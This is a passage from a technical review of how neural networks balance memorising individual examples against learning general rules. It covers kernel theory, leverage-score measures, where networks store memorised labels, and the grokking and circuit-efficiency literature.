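where g is the linear part of the prediction. The model's output on training example i is the sum of the first two terms, and λw_i is the error that remains. On a new input, the output is g alone.

The weights depend only on the sum μ⋆² + λ, so private features and a penalty have the same effect on predictions for new inputs. Both keep the rule from changing to fit individual labels. On the training examples, private features correct the rule's errors, which is benign overfitting in its simplest form, whereas a penalty leaves them uncorrected.

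Suppose a fact has the label +1 and the linear part gives −0.4, leaving a gap of 1.4. If the private feature supplies 39 per cent of the gap, the output is about +0.14 and the model recalls the fact. If it supplies 10 per cent, the output is −0.26 and the model gives the wrong label.

### When recall becomes perfect

For squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the memorisation error with the replica method, the same technique that Negri and colleagues used for Hopfield networks:

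memorisation error = ½ erfc(V/√(2q))

Here erfc is a standard function that gives the size of a normal distribution's tails. If a fact were left out of training, the model's output ω on it would have mean zero and variance q, and would be independent of the fact's random label y. Including the fact changes the output to (ω + Vy)/(1 + V), so V measures how strongly training pulls the output towards the label. The model forgets the fact only if ω has the opposite sign to y and a magnitude greater than V, and the formula gives the probability of this.

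The pull has two parts:

V = μ₁²/(λ + V̂) + μ⋆²/λ

The theory also determines V̂. If μ⋆ is positive, the second term grows without limit as the penalty λ shrinks to zero, while q stays finite. The memorisation error then falls to zero, whatever the number of examples or the share of facts.

A linear model has no second term. If it has more examples than dimensions, V rises only to 1/(n/d − 1), so it fails to store some facts even without a penalty. With fewer examples than dimensions it can store every fact, but it then learns the rule badly. At ε = 0.1 and without a penalty, its test error in that range is at least about 36 per cent and reaches 50 per cent when the number of examples equals the number of dimensions. A linear model cannot both store every fact and learn the rule exactly, because the exact rule would get half of the facts wrong.

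### The price of perfect recall

Farné and colleagues consider a case with ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples per dimension. A learner that knows how the data arise but not the hidden vector can achieve a test error of 0.2008 at best. With squared error and the best penalty, the linear model and the ReLU and erf kernels all reach 0.2084. The remaining numbers in the table come from the paper's formulas, with the private part and the penalty given relative to μ₁².

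| Kernel | Private part | Best penalty | Facts forgotten at best penalty | Test error without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0.94 | 24% | 22.9% |
| erf | 0.09 | 0.84 | 17% | 22.1% |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.3% | 21.2% |
| Ideal | 0.94 | 0 | 0% | 20.8% |

The private part and the best penalty always add up to 0.94, which is why the three learners have the same test error. They differ in how much of that total helps them recall facts. Without a penalty, the erf and ReLU kernels recall every fact, while the linear model forgets about 20 per cent of them.

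Farné and colleagues conclude that the ReLU kernel can combine good recall with good generalisation and that the erf kernel can't. This is true when one tunes the penalty to minimise test error. But if one removes the penalty, the erf kernel also has perfect recall, and its test error is less than one percentage point higher than that of the ReLU kernel.

The ideal private part is π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1. It grows with the share of facts, ε, from 0.57 near ε = 0 to 1.45 at ε = 0.2, but doesn't depend on the amount of data. A kernel with a larger private part recalls everything but learns the rule less well, and tuning the penalty can't correct this because the penalty can't be negative.

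The hinge loss stops penalising an answer once it is correct by a sufficient margin. With this loss, no kernel achieves both the lowest test error and perfect recall. The best penalised ReLU model reaches a test error of 0.2031, but its recall is less than perfect.

As the data grow, the test error of every kernel method with squared error falls in proportion to 1/√(n/d), even without a penalty. The best possible error falls faster, in proportion to 1/(n/d). Four times as much data halves the kernel method's error but would cut an ideal learner's error to a quarter. Farné and colleagues don't know whether any network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

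### A ranking with one exception

The facts in that model are random and scattered. In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Cheng and Lippl (2026) instead studied a single exception that contradicts the logic of a rule, and found that it can impair learning of the rule.

In Cheng and Lippl's main example, nine items are ranked from 1 (the strongest) to 9. The model learns that each item beats the next one down, but also that 6 beats 4, so items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. They test whether the model infers that 1 beats 3, which doesn't involve the loop, and that 3 beats 7, which requires reasoning through the loop. The second inference is debatable. They defend it with the example of poker hands, where the chances of one hand beating another contain similar loops but such inferences usually hold.

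For kernels that treat all items alike, they prove that the output for items j and k is

- r_j − r_k for a new pair
- m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k) for a training pair with the correct answer y, where m = a/(a + p)

The r values are the model's inferred ranks. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the private part of the kernel, called the conjunctivity factor, and p is the strength of the penalty. A typical ReLU network has an a of about 0.15. If a is 0, the model has only a ranking and can't represent a loop. If a is 1, the model is a lookup table and infers nothing. For values in between, the model fits every training pair once the penalty vanishes, as in the rules-and-facts model.

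The exception nevertheless distorts the ranks. Suppose the model has to fit every pair exactly, and uses private features only inside the loop. One solution gives items 1 to 9 the ranks

3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −3

Item 3 then correctly beats item 7, and each pair in the loop needs a private correction of size 1. But training prefers small weights, and the ranks at the two ends are large. Centring each end on zero gives much smaller ranks:

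1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5, 0, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −1.5

Neighbours outside the loop still differ by 1, so the model gets those pairs right. But item 3 now has a rank of −0.5 and item 7 a rank of 0.5, so the model predicts that 7 beats 3. The corrections inside the loop grow to between 2 and 2.5. Training produces a compromise between the two solutions. When private features are weak, large corrections are hard to make, so the ranks stay close to the first solution. When private features are strong, the ranks move towards the second, and the model can get comparisons across the loop consistently wrong.

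A stronger penalty makes this worse, although penalties usually help a model to generalise. This is because, as in the rules-and-facts model, a penalty has the same effect on new inputs as a larger private part. Some of that effect was useful in that model because it stopped scattered noise from distorting the rule. Here the penalty pushes the ranks in the wrong direction and also makes the model forget pairs in the loop.

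Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions by training four small language models, from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families, on invented rankings of sports teams and on poker hands. The models usually generalised well on pairs that didn't involve the loop. On pairs across the loop, some did well and others scored below 50 per cent, which means they had learned the wrong order. When only the output layer of Qwen3.5-4B was trained, a stronger penalty eventually reversed the model's answer for items 3 and 7 but never its answer for items 1 and 3. Few other theories would predict these specific errors. However, training only the output layer on fixed features is very close to what the theory describes, so the match on penalties is less surprising than it looks.

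### Fixed features and learned ones

Real inputs resemble one another, so two numbers can't fully describe a kernel on real data. Farné and colleagues tested how much this matters on CIFAR10 images. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were randomly labelled images of cars, a fifth of the training set. A kernel method showed the same general conflict between recalling the facts and keeping test error low. The best kernel setting also depended on whether they tuned the penalty. The theory predicts this dependence for the hinge loss, but not for the squared error they used.

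They then trained two convolutional networks, the standard design for images, on 6,144 pictures, including 1,228 cars with random labels. After training, they froze the features and refitted only the output layer, using different penalties. With random, untrained features, the output layer that was best on new cats and dogs got many of the cars' labels wrong. Features learned by the two-layer network reduced this conflict between generalising and memorising. With features from the four-layer network, the output layer that was best on new cats and dogs still gave every car its random label.

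This test is easier than the mathematical model in one respect. The facts are all cars, so a network can distinguish the exceptions by their inputs, whereas in the model a fact looks like any other input. Farné and colleagues also caution that depth may not have caused the improvement.

The frozen features had also been trained on the random labels, so much of the memorising may have happened before the output layer was refitted. An experiment by Feldman and Zhang suggests that this happens. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its features, and retrained only the last layer on each of thousands of random subsets of the images. At their threshold of 0.25, only 38 training images counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. Leaving an image out of the last layer's training made almost no difference, because the features had already placed it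 near other images of its class.

Kernel theory takes those features as given. Every example has a private feature of the same strength, whether or not it needs one, so the theory can't explain how a trained network comes to store some examples and not others. It also can't show whether a network of limited width would store examples in superposition, as Henighan and colleagues proposed, or how a transformer trained on sums with some wrong answers learns both to add and to reproduce those wrong answers. These questions depend on how training changes the hidden layers, which the theory treats as fixed.

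## Measuring memorised examples inside image classifiers

If Henighan and colleagues' theory is right, a trained network of limited width, unlike the kernel models, gives only some examples their own direction and handles the rest with generalising features. A suitable measurement of the network's activations should then show which examples have their own direction. Chris Olah was the first to try this outside the toy network, in a comment that Henighan and colleagues published with their paper.

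Superposition is hard to study in real networks because nobody knows in advance which features a network uses. Data-point features are an exception, because the candidates are the training examples themselves. Olah could therefore adapt the toy network's measure of example dimensionality to an ordinary classifier. Example dimensionality is roughly the share of a hidden dimension dedicated to a single example.

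### Maximal data dimensionality

The toy formula measures overlap along an example's whole hidden vector. In a real classifier, even a memorised image probably activates some generalising features, and these shared parts could hide a small part unique to that image. Suppose three examples have the hidden vector (1, 0) and a fourth has (1, 0.1). The formula gives the fourth a dimensionality of 0.25, as if all four examples shared one dimension, although only the fourth has a component along the second axis.

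Olah's maximal data dimensionality instead uses the direction v in which example i stands out most:

D*_i = sup_v (v·h_i)² / Σ_j (v·h_j)²

Here h_i is the hidden vector of example i, the sum runs over all training examples, and "sup" means the largest value over all v. For the fourth example, the best choice is v = (0, 1). The other three examples contribute nothing in that direction, so D* is 1, the highest possible value.

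Olah calculated D* for a network with one hidden layer of 512 units, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Most training images had roughly the same D* score, but a few scored almost 100 times the typical value, and these tended to be odd-looking digits. Olah was tempted to believe that the network had memorised them as special cases, but called the evidence far from conclusive.

### The same quantity in statistics

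D* turns out to be a standard statistical quantity. Let C = Σ_j h_j h_jᵀ, so that the denominator is vᵀCv, and suppose for now that C has an inverse. Substituting u = C^½v turns the ratio into

(u · C^(−½)h_i)² / ‖u‖²

This is largest when u points in the same direction as C^(−½)h_i, and its value is then the squared length of that vector:

D*_i = h_iᵀ C⁻¹ h_i

Statisticians call this the leverage score of example i. *Computing Approximate ℓp Sensitivities* (Padmanabhan, Woodruff and Zhang, 2023) states the same identity in a general study of how to find the most important points in a dataset.

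The scores add up to the trace of C⁻¹C, which is the number of hidden dimensions. If the activations do not span the whole space, C has no inverse. With a generalised inverse in its place, the scores add up to the rank of C, which is the number of independent directions the activations occupy.

If three examples are at (1, 0) and one is at (0, 1), then C has 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and C⁻¹ has 1/3 and 1 in the same places. The three examples at (1, 0) each score 1/3 and the one at (0, 1) scores 1, so the scores add up to 2.

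With the formula, nobody has to search for the best v. Marius Hobbhahn, who repeated Olah's measurement, searched for it numerically and warned that stopping the search too early gives a curve that looks meaningful but leads to wrong conclusions.

The fixed total also means that the average D* score can't show whether a network memorises or generalises. With 60,000 training images and 512 active units, the average is 512/60,000, or about 0.0085, in either case. In the toy network with two hidden dimensions, the scores add up to 2 whether the hidden vectors form a polygon of examples or a pentagon of features. Only the spread of the scores can indicate memorisation, and even the spread disappears if a layer is wide enough to give all the training examples linearly independent hidden vectors, because every score then equals the maximum of 1.

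Leverage also doesn't depend on how large an example's unique component is. *Uniform Sampling for Matrix Approximation* (2014) points out that a data point has a leverage of 1 if any component of it is at right angles to all the other data points. The fourth example, at (1, 0.1), would still have a leverage of 1 if it were at (1, 0.001), even if so small a difference had no effect on the later layers.

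### Unusual inputs or stored examples

In linear regression, the leverage of an example is how much its fitted output changes when its own target changes by 1. If we fit a linear output layer to the hidden vectors by least squares, the output changes by 1 for the example alone on its axis. For one of the three examples that share an axis, it changes by only a third, because the fit depends equally on all three targets.

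D* therefore measures how easily a linear layer could store a separate answer for an example, not whether the network has stored one. The formula does not include the labels, so they can affect D* only by changing the activations during training. An ordinary 3 mislabelled as a 7 has to be memorised, but its D* may be average. A strangely drawn 7 may have a high D* even if the network recognises it from the same strokes as any other 7.

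Leverage has long been used to identify outliers in regression, as *Efficient Data-Driven Leverage Score Sampling Algorithm for the Minimum Volume Covering Ellipsoid* (2024) notes. Olah also mentioned that it is closely connected to the likelihood of an example under a Gaussian distribution fitted to the activations. If the Gaussian is centred on zero, the log-likelihood is a constant minus T·D*/2, where T is the number of training examples. A high D* therefore means that the pattern of activations is improbable, and an odd image can have a high D* even in a network never trained on it.

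Hobbhahn's tests mostly fit this less exciting interpretation. On 50,000 MNIST images, Hobbhahn found much the same distribution of scores as Olah. Networks trained from different random starting weights also ranked the images similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.87 for every pair of networks (1 would mean an identical order). So D* measures something consistent, but the networks could agree either because they all memorise the same images or because the same images are always unusual.

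The comparison with untrained networks supports the second explanation. The curve of scores barely changed between random initialisation and the end of training, and the ranking stayed very similar. A network with random weights has not stored anything, so most of the ranking must come from the images themselves.

Hobbhahn also expected stronger weight decay to flatten the curve by discouraging memorisation, but it made little difference. The few training images that a trained network got wrong were spread almost evenly over the ranking. The network cannot have memorised the correct labels of these images, so they should have had low scores if D* measured successful storage. Other patterns also suggest that the scores depend on the input images themselves. Zeros scored higher than ones on average, and thickly drawn digits looked exceptional unless the images were first scaled to the same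 length, as Olah had done.

The toy network gave more encouraging results. Hobbhahn found nearly equal scores on small training sets and a sloping curve on larger ones, as the theory predicts. The fixed total forces the average score to fall as examples are added, but it doesn't force the curve to slope. D* may therefore be informative when all the inputs are about equally unusual, as in the toy data. For real images, comparing an image's score in networks trained with and without that image would be better, because it would be closer to the counterfactual definition of memorisation.

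### Dimensionality and useful features

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) tested the original toy measures on a task whose labels they could control. They trained networks with four hidden layers on an artificial rule with 30 inputs, each either +1 or −1, then trained them again with the labels shuffled among the examples, which forces a network to memorise. The dimensionality of the examples did not distinguish the two cases.

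Feature dimensionality did slightly better. With 20,000 examples and true answers, a few inputs to the first layer had a substantial share of a dimension and most had almost none, as one would hope. But this pattern disappeared in deeper layers, and rescaling the network's output could change the distribution considerably. With 100 examples, the distributions for true and shuffled answers looked alike. Göring and colleagues concluded that feature dimensionality is useful for measuring superposition but doesn't reliably show feature quality, which they define as how much the learned features improve predictions on new data. Even a clear pattern is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs matter, and this is usually unknown outside artificial tasks.

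### Memorisation in the last layers

Instead of having to identify memorised examples, other researchers created them by giving images random labels. They then asked which part of the network was responsible for fitting those labels.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, randomised half the labels in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained their main network, a convolutional network called VGG-16, for up to 1,000 passes through the data without weight decay. At each layer, they treated the activations for 50 images of a class as a cloud of points and calculated how easily flat boundaries could separate the clouds. They did this twice for the images with random labels, grouping them first by the random label and then by the true one.

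At the point of best test accuracy, the true classes of the randomly labelled images became easier to separate with depth, even though training was pushing the network towards other labels. By the end of training, the early layers had hardly changed and still grouped these images by true class. In the last few layers, the grouping switched abruptly to the random labels, and the true classes became mixed up again.

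Stephenson and colleagues then reset one layer at a time to its weights from earlier in training. When they reset only the last convolutional layer, the network's accuracy on new images was more than 90 per cent of its peak during training, even though the three layers after it kept their final weights. They concluded that memorisation happens mainly in the deeper layers.

### Memorisation in scattered neurons

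In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) disputed the view that networks memorise examples in their last few layers. They gave a tenth of the training images wrong labels and trained several networks, including ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR10. Restoring a late layer's weights from before the network had learned the wrong labels had little effect on its ability to reproduce them.

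In a stricter test, they reset one layer to its initial random weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, keeping the other layers frozen. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retrained layer had never seen those images. The other layers must therefore have held enough information to reproduce the labels. A failure would not show that they lacked this information, because retraining could have found a different solution. When one layer of an MNIST network was retrained, the share of mislabelled images given their wrong labels rose above 70 per cent during retraining but ended below 10 per cent.

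Maini and colleagues next looked at single neurons. In convolutional layers, they counted each channel, which applies one filter across the image, as a neuron. For each image, they repeatedly switched off the neuron that mattered most to its prediction while trying to preserve predictions on other images. They had to switch off 5.1 neurons on average to change the prediction for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. The critical neurons were spread over several layers, and their distribution was similar for both kinds of image.

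This shows that memorised predictions are fragile, but not that five neurons hold each memory. A prediction may depend on many neurons and still fail when a few are missing. *Finding DoRI* (2025) raises a related concern about image generators, where very different activation patterns can lead to the same memorised image.

The counts are evidence against a lookup table with a separate neuron for every example. A tenth of CIFAR10 is 5,000 images, so at about five critical neurons each, there are about 25,000 image-neuron pairs. A ResNet-9 has at most a few thousand channels, so many images must depend on the same ones. This overlap is what we would expect from superposition, although Maini and colleagues did not test whether each image had its own direction.

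They also showed that training can force memorisation into chosen neurons. In their "example-tied dropout", some neurons are always active, while others are active only for particular training images. Switching off the second group after training on CIFAR10 had these effects:

| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled training images (wrong label counts as correct) | 99.3% | 3.1% |
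| Other training images | 99.9% | 90.8% |
| New images | 79.3% | 82.7% |

Most of the images that the network lost, among those whose labels had not been changed for the experiment, were ambiguous, unusual or already mislabelled in the original dataset. The experiment shows that a network can keep memorised and general information largely apart when its design encourages this, though ordinary training does not necessarily separate them.

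### Why the answers differ

The two studies used different data, networks and amounts of label noise, and they measured different things. Stephenson and colleagues asked where the random labels become visible in the activations and which layer has to change for the network to do well on new images again. Maini and colleagues asked which layers the network needs to reproduce the wrong labels. A late layer can cause much of the error on new images even if earlier layers contain the details that identify each memorised image.

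The example at (1, 0.1) shows how this could happen. Its small private component hardly changes the shape of its class's cloud, so the early layers would appear to contain only general features. A later layer can amplify the component and use it to produce a different label, and the image moves to another group only at that point.

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) found evidence in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* that memorisation builds up gradually across layers. They studied self-supervised networks, which learn from images without labels, often by producing similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. Their score for a layer compares how stable its output is in networks trained with and without an image. In a ResNet-9, the average score rose from 0.09 after the first layer to 0.31 after the eighth, with each layer adding only about 0.03. Memorisation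 is therefore highest in the final activations, but every layer contributes to it.

They also scored single units by comparing a unit's highest average response to a single image with its mean response to all the others. A unit with a score of 1 responds to only one image, so it is close to a data-point feature with its own neuron. High-scoring units occurred in every layer of the self-supervised networks. In a network trained with labels, most units in the later layers responded more selectively to a class than to a single image.

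Like D*, the unit score may partly reflect how unusual an image is, because it involves no comparison with a network trained without the image. Some units still scored highly when Wang and colleagues used differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any one example. The high-scoring units are also not data-point features in the strict sense, because they are useful for more than one image. Switching off the highest-scoring tenth of units in each layer reduced accuracy on CIFAR10 from 70.4 to 53.0 per cent, while switching off random units reduced it to 58.1 per cent.

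Later studies have not agreed on which layers memorise examples. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that the neurons most important for memorising examples from minority groups were spread over several early layers, which agrees with Maini and colleagues. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) studied 12 language classification tasks and found that the location of memorisation depended on the task. It suggests the disagreement in earlier work may come from different experiments and different definitions of memorisation.

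Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) found in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* that the kind of memorised example also matters. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR10 with 500 added images of random noise, each randomly labelled. They used Fisher information, which measures how much the network's outputs change when its weights move in a given direction, averaged over many images. A direction that affects the outputs for only one image has a low value compared with one that affects many, because averaging dilutes its effect.

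In the first layer, keeping only the weight components along the top 45 or so directions gave nearly full accuracy on ordinary photographs but less than 30 per cent on the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both kinds of image rose together as directions were added, so the method could not separate them. If memorisation were confined to the last layers, one would expect almost the reverse. With mislabelled photographs instead of noise, the method achieved some separation in a late convolutional layer, but mainly when the Fisher information was computed from correctly labelled images alone.

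Bernstein and colleagues also removed the directions that mattered most for one memorised image and measured the effect on the others. Removing nine directions for one noise image lowered accuracy across all the noise images from 100 to 75.6 per cent. The same procedure for a mislabelled photograph left accuracy across the mislabelled photographs at 99.8 per cent. The noise images evidently share much of their storage. Superposition could explain this, but so could a general feature for "looks like noise" that helps the network recognise all 500.

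## Which solution training finds first, and which one lasts

Henighan and colleagues' theory describes two end states but does not explain how training moves a network between them. The clearest case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples perfectly but does badly on new ones for a long time. Then, with further training on the same examples, it starts to get the new ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues discovered this in small transformers learning simple mathematical operations.

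### A table of sums and a rule

The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Most grokking experiments use a larger clock, often with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 = 37. This gives 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible addition problems, and the network trains on some of them. It receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so the input doesn't show that 57 comes after 56.

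A network can fit the training set with a table that stores the answer to each training sum, but the table is useless for any other sum. It can also use a trigonometric rule, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this rule in the weights of a one-layer transformer. They had trained it on 30 per cent of the sums, about 3,830, with a weight decay of 1. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of 2πka/113 for a few whole numbers k, called frequencies. It combines these for the two inputs a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

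score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Every cosine equals 1 when c is correct. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the highest-scoring wrong answer would then score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from the correct answer's 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five have equal weight, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one scores about 2.6.

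Nanda and colleagues checked the rule by removing parts of the computation. When they kept only the five frequencies in the network's scores, its loss fell by 70 per cent. When they instead removed the ten directions in the hidden layer that carry the cosines and sines, the network did worse than guessing.

### Three phases behind one jump

The network soon got every training sum right, but its accuracy on new sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set). To find out what happened in between, Nanda and colleagues tracked two quantities. The restricted loss is the error when only the five frequencies are kept in the scores, so it falls as the rule develops. The excluded loss is the training error when those frequencies are removed, so it is low when the network can rely on its table.

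| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

The network therefore built the rule gradually, over thousands of epochs in which its test results hardly changed. During that time the table still contributed wrong scores for sums outside the training set. Accuracy on new sums jumped only when weight decay removed the table.

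These measures can't predict when a network will grok. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Researchers also understand the table much less well than the rule. For excluded loss, the table is whatever is left after removing the five frequencies, so the experiment doesn't show whether the table consists of data-point features in superposition.

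### The cost of a table and the cost of a rule

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use the size of the weights each solution needs to explain why training replaces the table even when it already gives the right answers. A classifier with perfect accuracy can still lower its loss by raising the score of the correct answer. Larger weights raise the scores, but weight decay penalises them. If a network contains two circuits (parts that each carry out one computation) that both give the right training answers, the better trade-off comes from strengthening the one that produces higher scores for the same weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Varma and colleagues call this circuit more efficient.

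A table needs more weight for every example it stores, while the rule already covers new examples. Suppose each stored sum adds the same amount to the sum of the squared weights, so the table's norm grows with the square root of the number of sums. With invented numbers, the two costs might be:

| Training sums | Norm of the table | Norm of the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 30 | table |
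| 400 | 20 | 30 | table |
| 900 | 30 | 30 | equal |
| 1,600 | 40 | 30 | rule |
| 3,600 | 60 | 30 | rule |

The critical dataset size, at which the table and the rule incur equal penalties from weight decay, is 900 sums in this example. Weight decay penalises the square of the norm, so at 3,600 sums the table's penalty is four times the rule's. The table's penalty can rise much more steeply than this. In the toy network with two hidden dimensions, the sum of the squared weights needed for perfect storage grows with the cube of the number of examples.

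A general rule that needs smaller weights than memorisation to produce the same outputs leads to grokking only if the network also learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two ready-made circuits, one general and one memorising, whose strengths training could adjust. When training strengthened both circuits at the same speed, the network generalised without delay. When the general circuit needed larger weights than the memorising one, the network never generalised.

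They also measured, in real networks, the norm each solution needs for a given score. To get networks with only a table, they trained on random answers. For the rule, they used networks that were trained on large datasets and got more than 95 per cent of their output from the trigonometric part. As predicted, the table's norm rose with the size of the dataset and the rule's did not. The results varied a lot with the random starting weights, probably because different versions of the same solution need different norms for the same score.

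### Returning to the table when the data are cut

The account also predicts that a network that has already learned the rule should go back to the table if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, because the table is then the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the sums until they generalised perfectly, then continued with a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the removed sums fell to nearly zero. They call this ungrokking, and they also found it on other modular arithmetic tasks and on tasks that combine permutations.

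This is strong evidence for the account. The network already had the rule, so difficulty in finding it can't explain the return to memorising. New training examples didn't overwrite the rule either, since Varma and colleagues only removed examples.

The point at which accuracy collapsed was also almost independent of the strength of weight decay. The account predicts this because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both solutions in the same proportion. It would also explain why weight decay did not move the switch from examples to features in Jermyn's toy networks, although the switch in those networks depended on how often each feature recurred.

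Near the critical size, the two solutions should be about equally strong. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, and at least six improved late and reached only middling accuracy. But the critical size depended on a network's history. One network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy on new sums with roughly 2,000 training sums, while networks that had already learned the rule kept about the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues therefore call the critical size an "oversimplified concept". Efficiency alone doesn't determine the outcome, because training has to find a solution before it can favour it.

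### Weight decay and the length of the delay

Weaker weight decay makes grokking slower. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks trained on modular addition and multiplication together took about 13,000 steps to grok addition with a weight decay of 1.0, 45,000 with 0.2 and 98,000 with 0.1. Networks trained without weight decay never grokked it.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a similar pattern for regression. Training first moves quickly to some solution that fits the data, as if there were no weight decay. It then moves slowly through solutions that fit equally well, towards those with a smaller norm.

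Too much weight decay prevents learning altogether. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports this for a network of about 12,000 parameters that added numbers on a ten-hour clock. The network grokked in 20 per cent of runs without weight decay, 90 per cent with a weight decay of 0.1 and none with 1.0.

Some researchers concluded that a network groks when its weight norm falls to a critical value. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, tested this by holding the norm fixed. They used a small network without attention and a 59-hour clock. Left alone, the network grokked when its norm had fallen to about 54.6. They then rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm at a chosen value:

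| Norm held at | Median steps until grokking |
|---|---|
| 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every norm tested, so it does not have to reach a critical value, but a larger norm made the delay much longer. If training had stopped at 20,000 steps, the network in the last row would have looked as if it had failed to generalise. Rescaling the weights once and then letting the norm change freely had little effect. The efficiency account is compatible with these results, because a network with a fixed norm can still raise its scores by moving weight from the lookup table to the rule.

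Ordinary runs, in which the norm can change freely, support the same interpretation. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs that generalised some time after memorising, and the norm fell between the two points in all of them. The speed of the fall predicted the length of the delay, but the norm at the time of memorising did not. The effect may be weaker in larger models, however. Truong and colleagues found that layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales the activations, largely removed the link between the total norm and the delay.

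### Grokking without weight decay

The most serious objection to the efficiency account is that networks can grok without weight decay. Varma and colleagues knew of such cases, so they considered their explanation incomplete. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) showed that rounding errors are part of the reason networks usually fail to grok without weight decay.

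Once a network gets every training answer right, it can reduce its loss by multiplying all its scores by a growing constant. Calculating the loss involves adding up the exponentials of the scores. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number smaller than about 0.0000001 to 1 has no effect, so a wrong answer's exponential disappears from the sum when its score is about 16 below the correct answer's. If this happens to all the wrong answers, the loss is exactly zero and training on that example no longer raises the correct answer's score, so learning can stop before the rule has formed.

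Prieto and colleagues replaced the exponential with a function that grows more slowly. Networks then grokked without weight decay while their weight norm increased substantially, so grokking does not require a falling norm.

This is compatible with the idea that training favours efficient circuits, since efficiency is the score a circuit produces for a given norm, and this ratio can improve while the norm grows. For some types of network, mathematicians have proved that gradient descent without weight decay slowly increases the correct answer's lead over other answers, relative to the size of the weights. Rounding errors would stop this process early, while weight decay would speed it up and prevent those errors. On this reading, the two explanations are compatible, but weight decay is only one reason training prefers the rule.

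The norm may not be the only relevant quantity. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) reports that penalties favouring sparse weights (mostly zeros) or weight matrices with few independent directions also produce grokking.

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) object to the account on different grounds in *When Data Falls Short*. They trained a network on only 20 per cent of the sums on a 107-hour clock, and it never generalised unless it also learned to imitate the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked a 113-hour clock. This worked without weight decay and with a rising norm, so they regard it as refuting explanations based on weight decay. But the grokked network's probabilities contain information about the rule that the bare answers lack, so the result mainly shows that the critical size depends on the information in each example.

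Weight decay may still affect whether the rule lasts. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that grokked without weight decay and then, after much more training, lost its ability to generalise. In the same experiment with a small weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy stayed at its peak.

### How much depends on the optimiser

Prieto and colleagues also changed the optimiser, the procedure that uses the gradient (the direction in which the loss changes fastest) to update the weights. Their version removes the part of the gradient that points along the current weights, so the network can't lower its loss just by scaling up its weights. Without weight decay, one such network reached 100 per cent accuracy on new sums within 400 steps, with no initial period of overfitting. The long delay is therefore not inherent to the task.

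The learning rule also affects which solution a network reaches, according to *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026). *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that the best weight decay was 0.001 for a simple network trained with plain gradient descent and 5.0 for a transformer trained with AdamW. The same weight decay can therefore have very different effects in two experiments.

Theory suggests, however, that a network can generalise without a refined optimiser. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks at random from all the weight settings of a large network that fit the training data, without searching for a simple one. They prove that the resulting network will probably generalise if a much smaller network can express the true rule and there are enough examples.

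This is because the small network fits inside the large one in very many ways. Suppose only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of all weight settings carries out the rule. A network that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs gets all n random training examples right with probability 0.9ⁿ. For 1,000 examples this is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so settings that just happen to fit could vastly outnumber those that carry out the rule. For 3,000 examples it is about 10⁻¹³⁷, and nearly all the settings that fit carry out the rule. The two kinds are equally common at about 2,200 examples, so this simplified calculation gives a critical dataset size without weight decay or any training.

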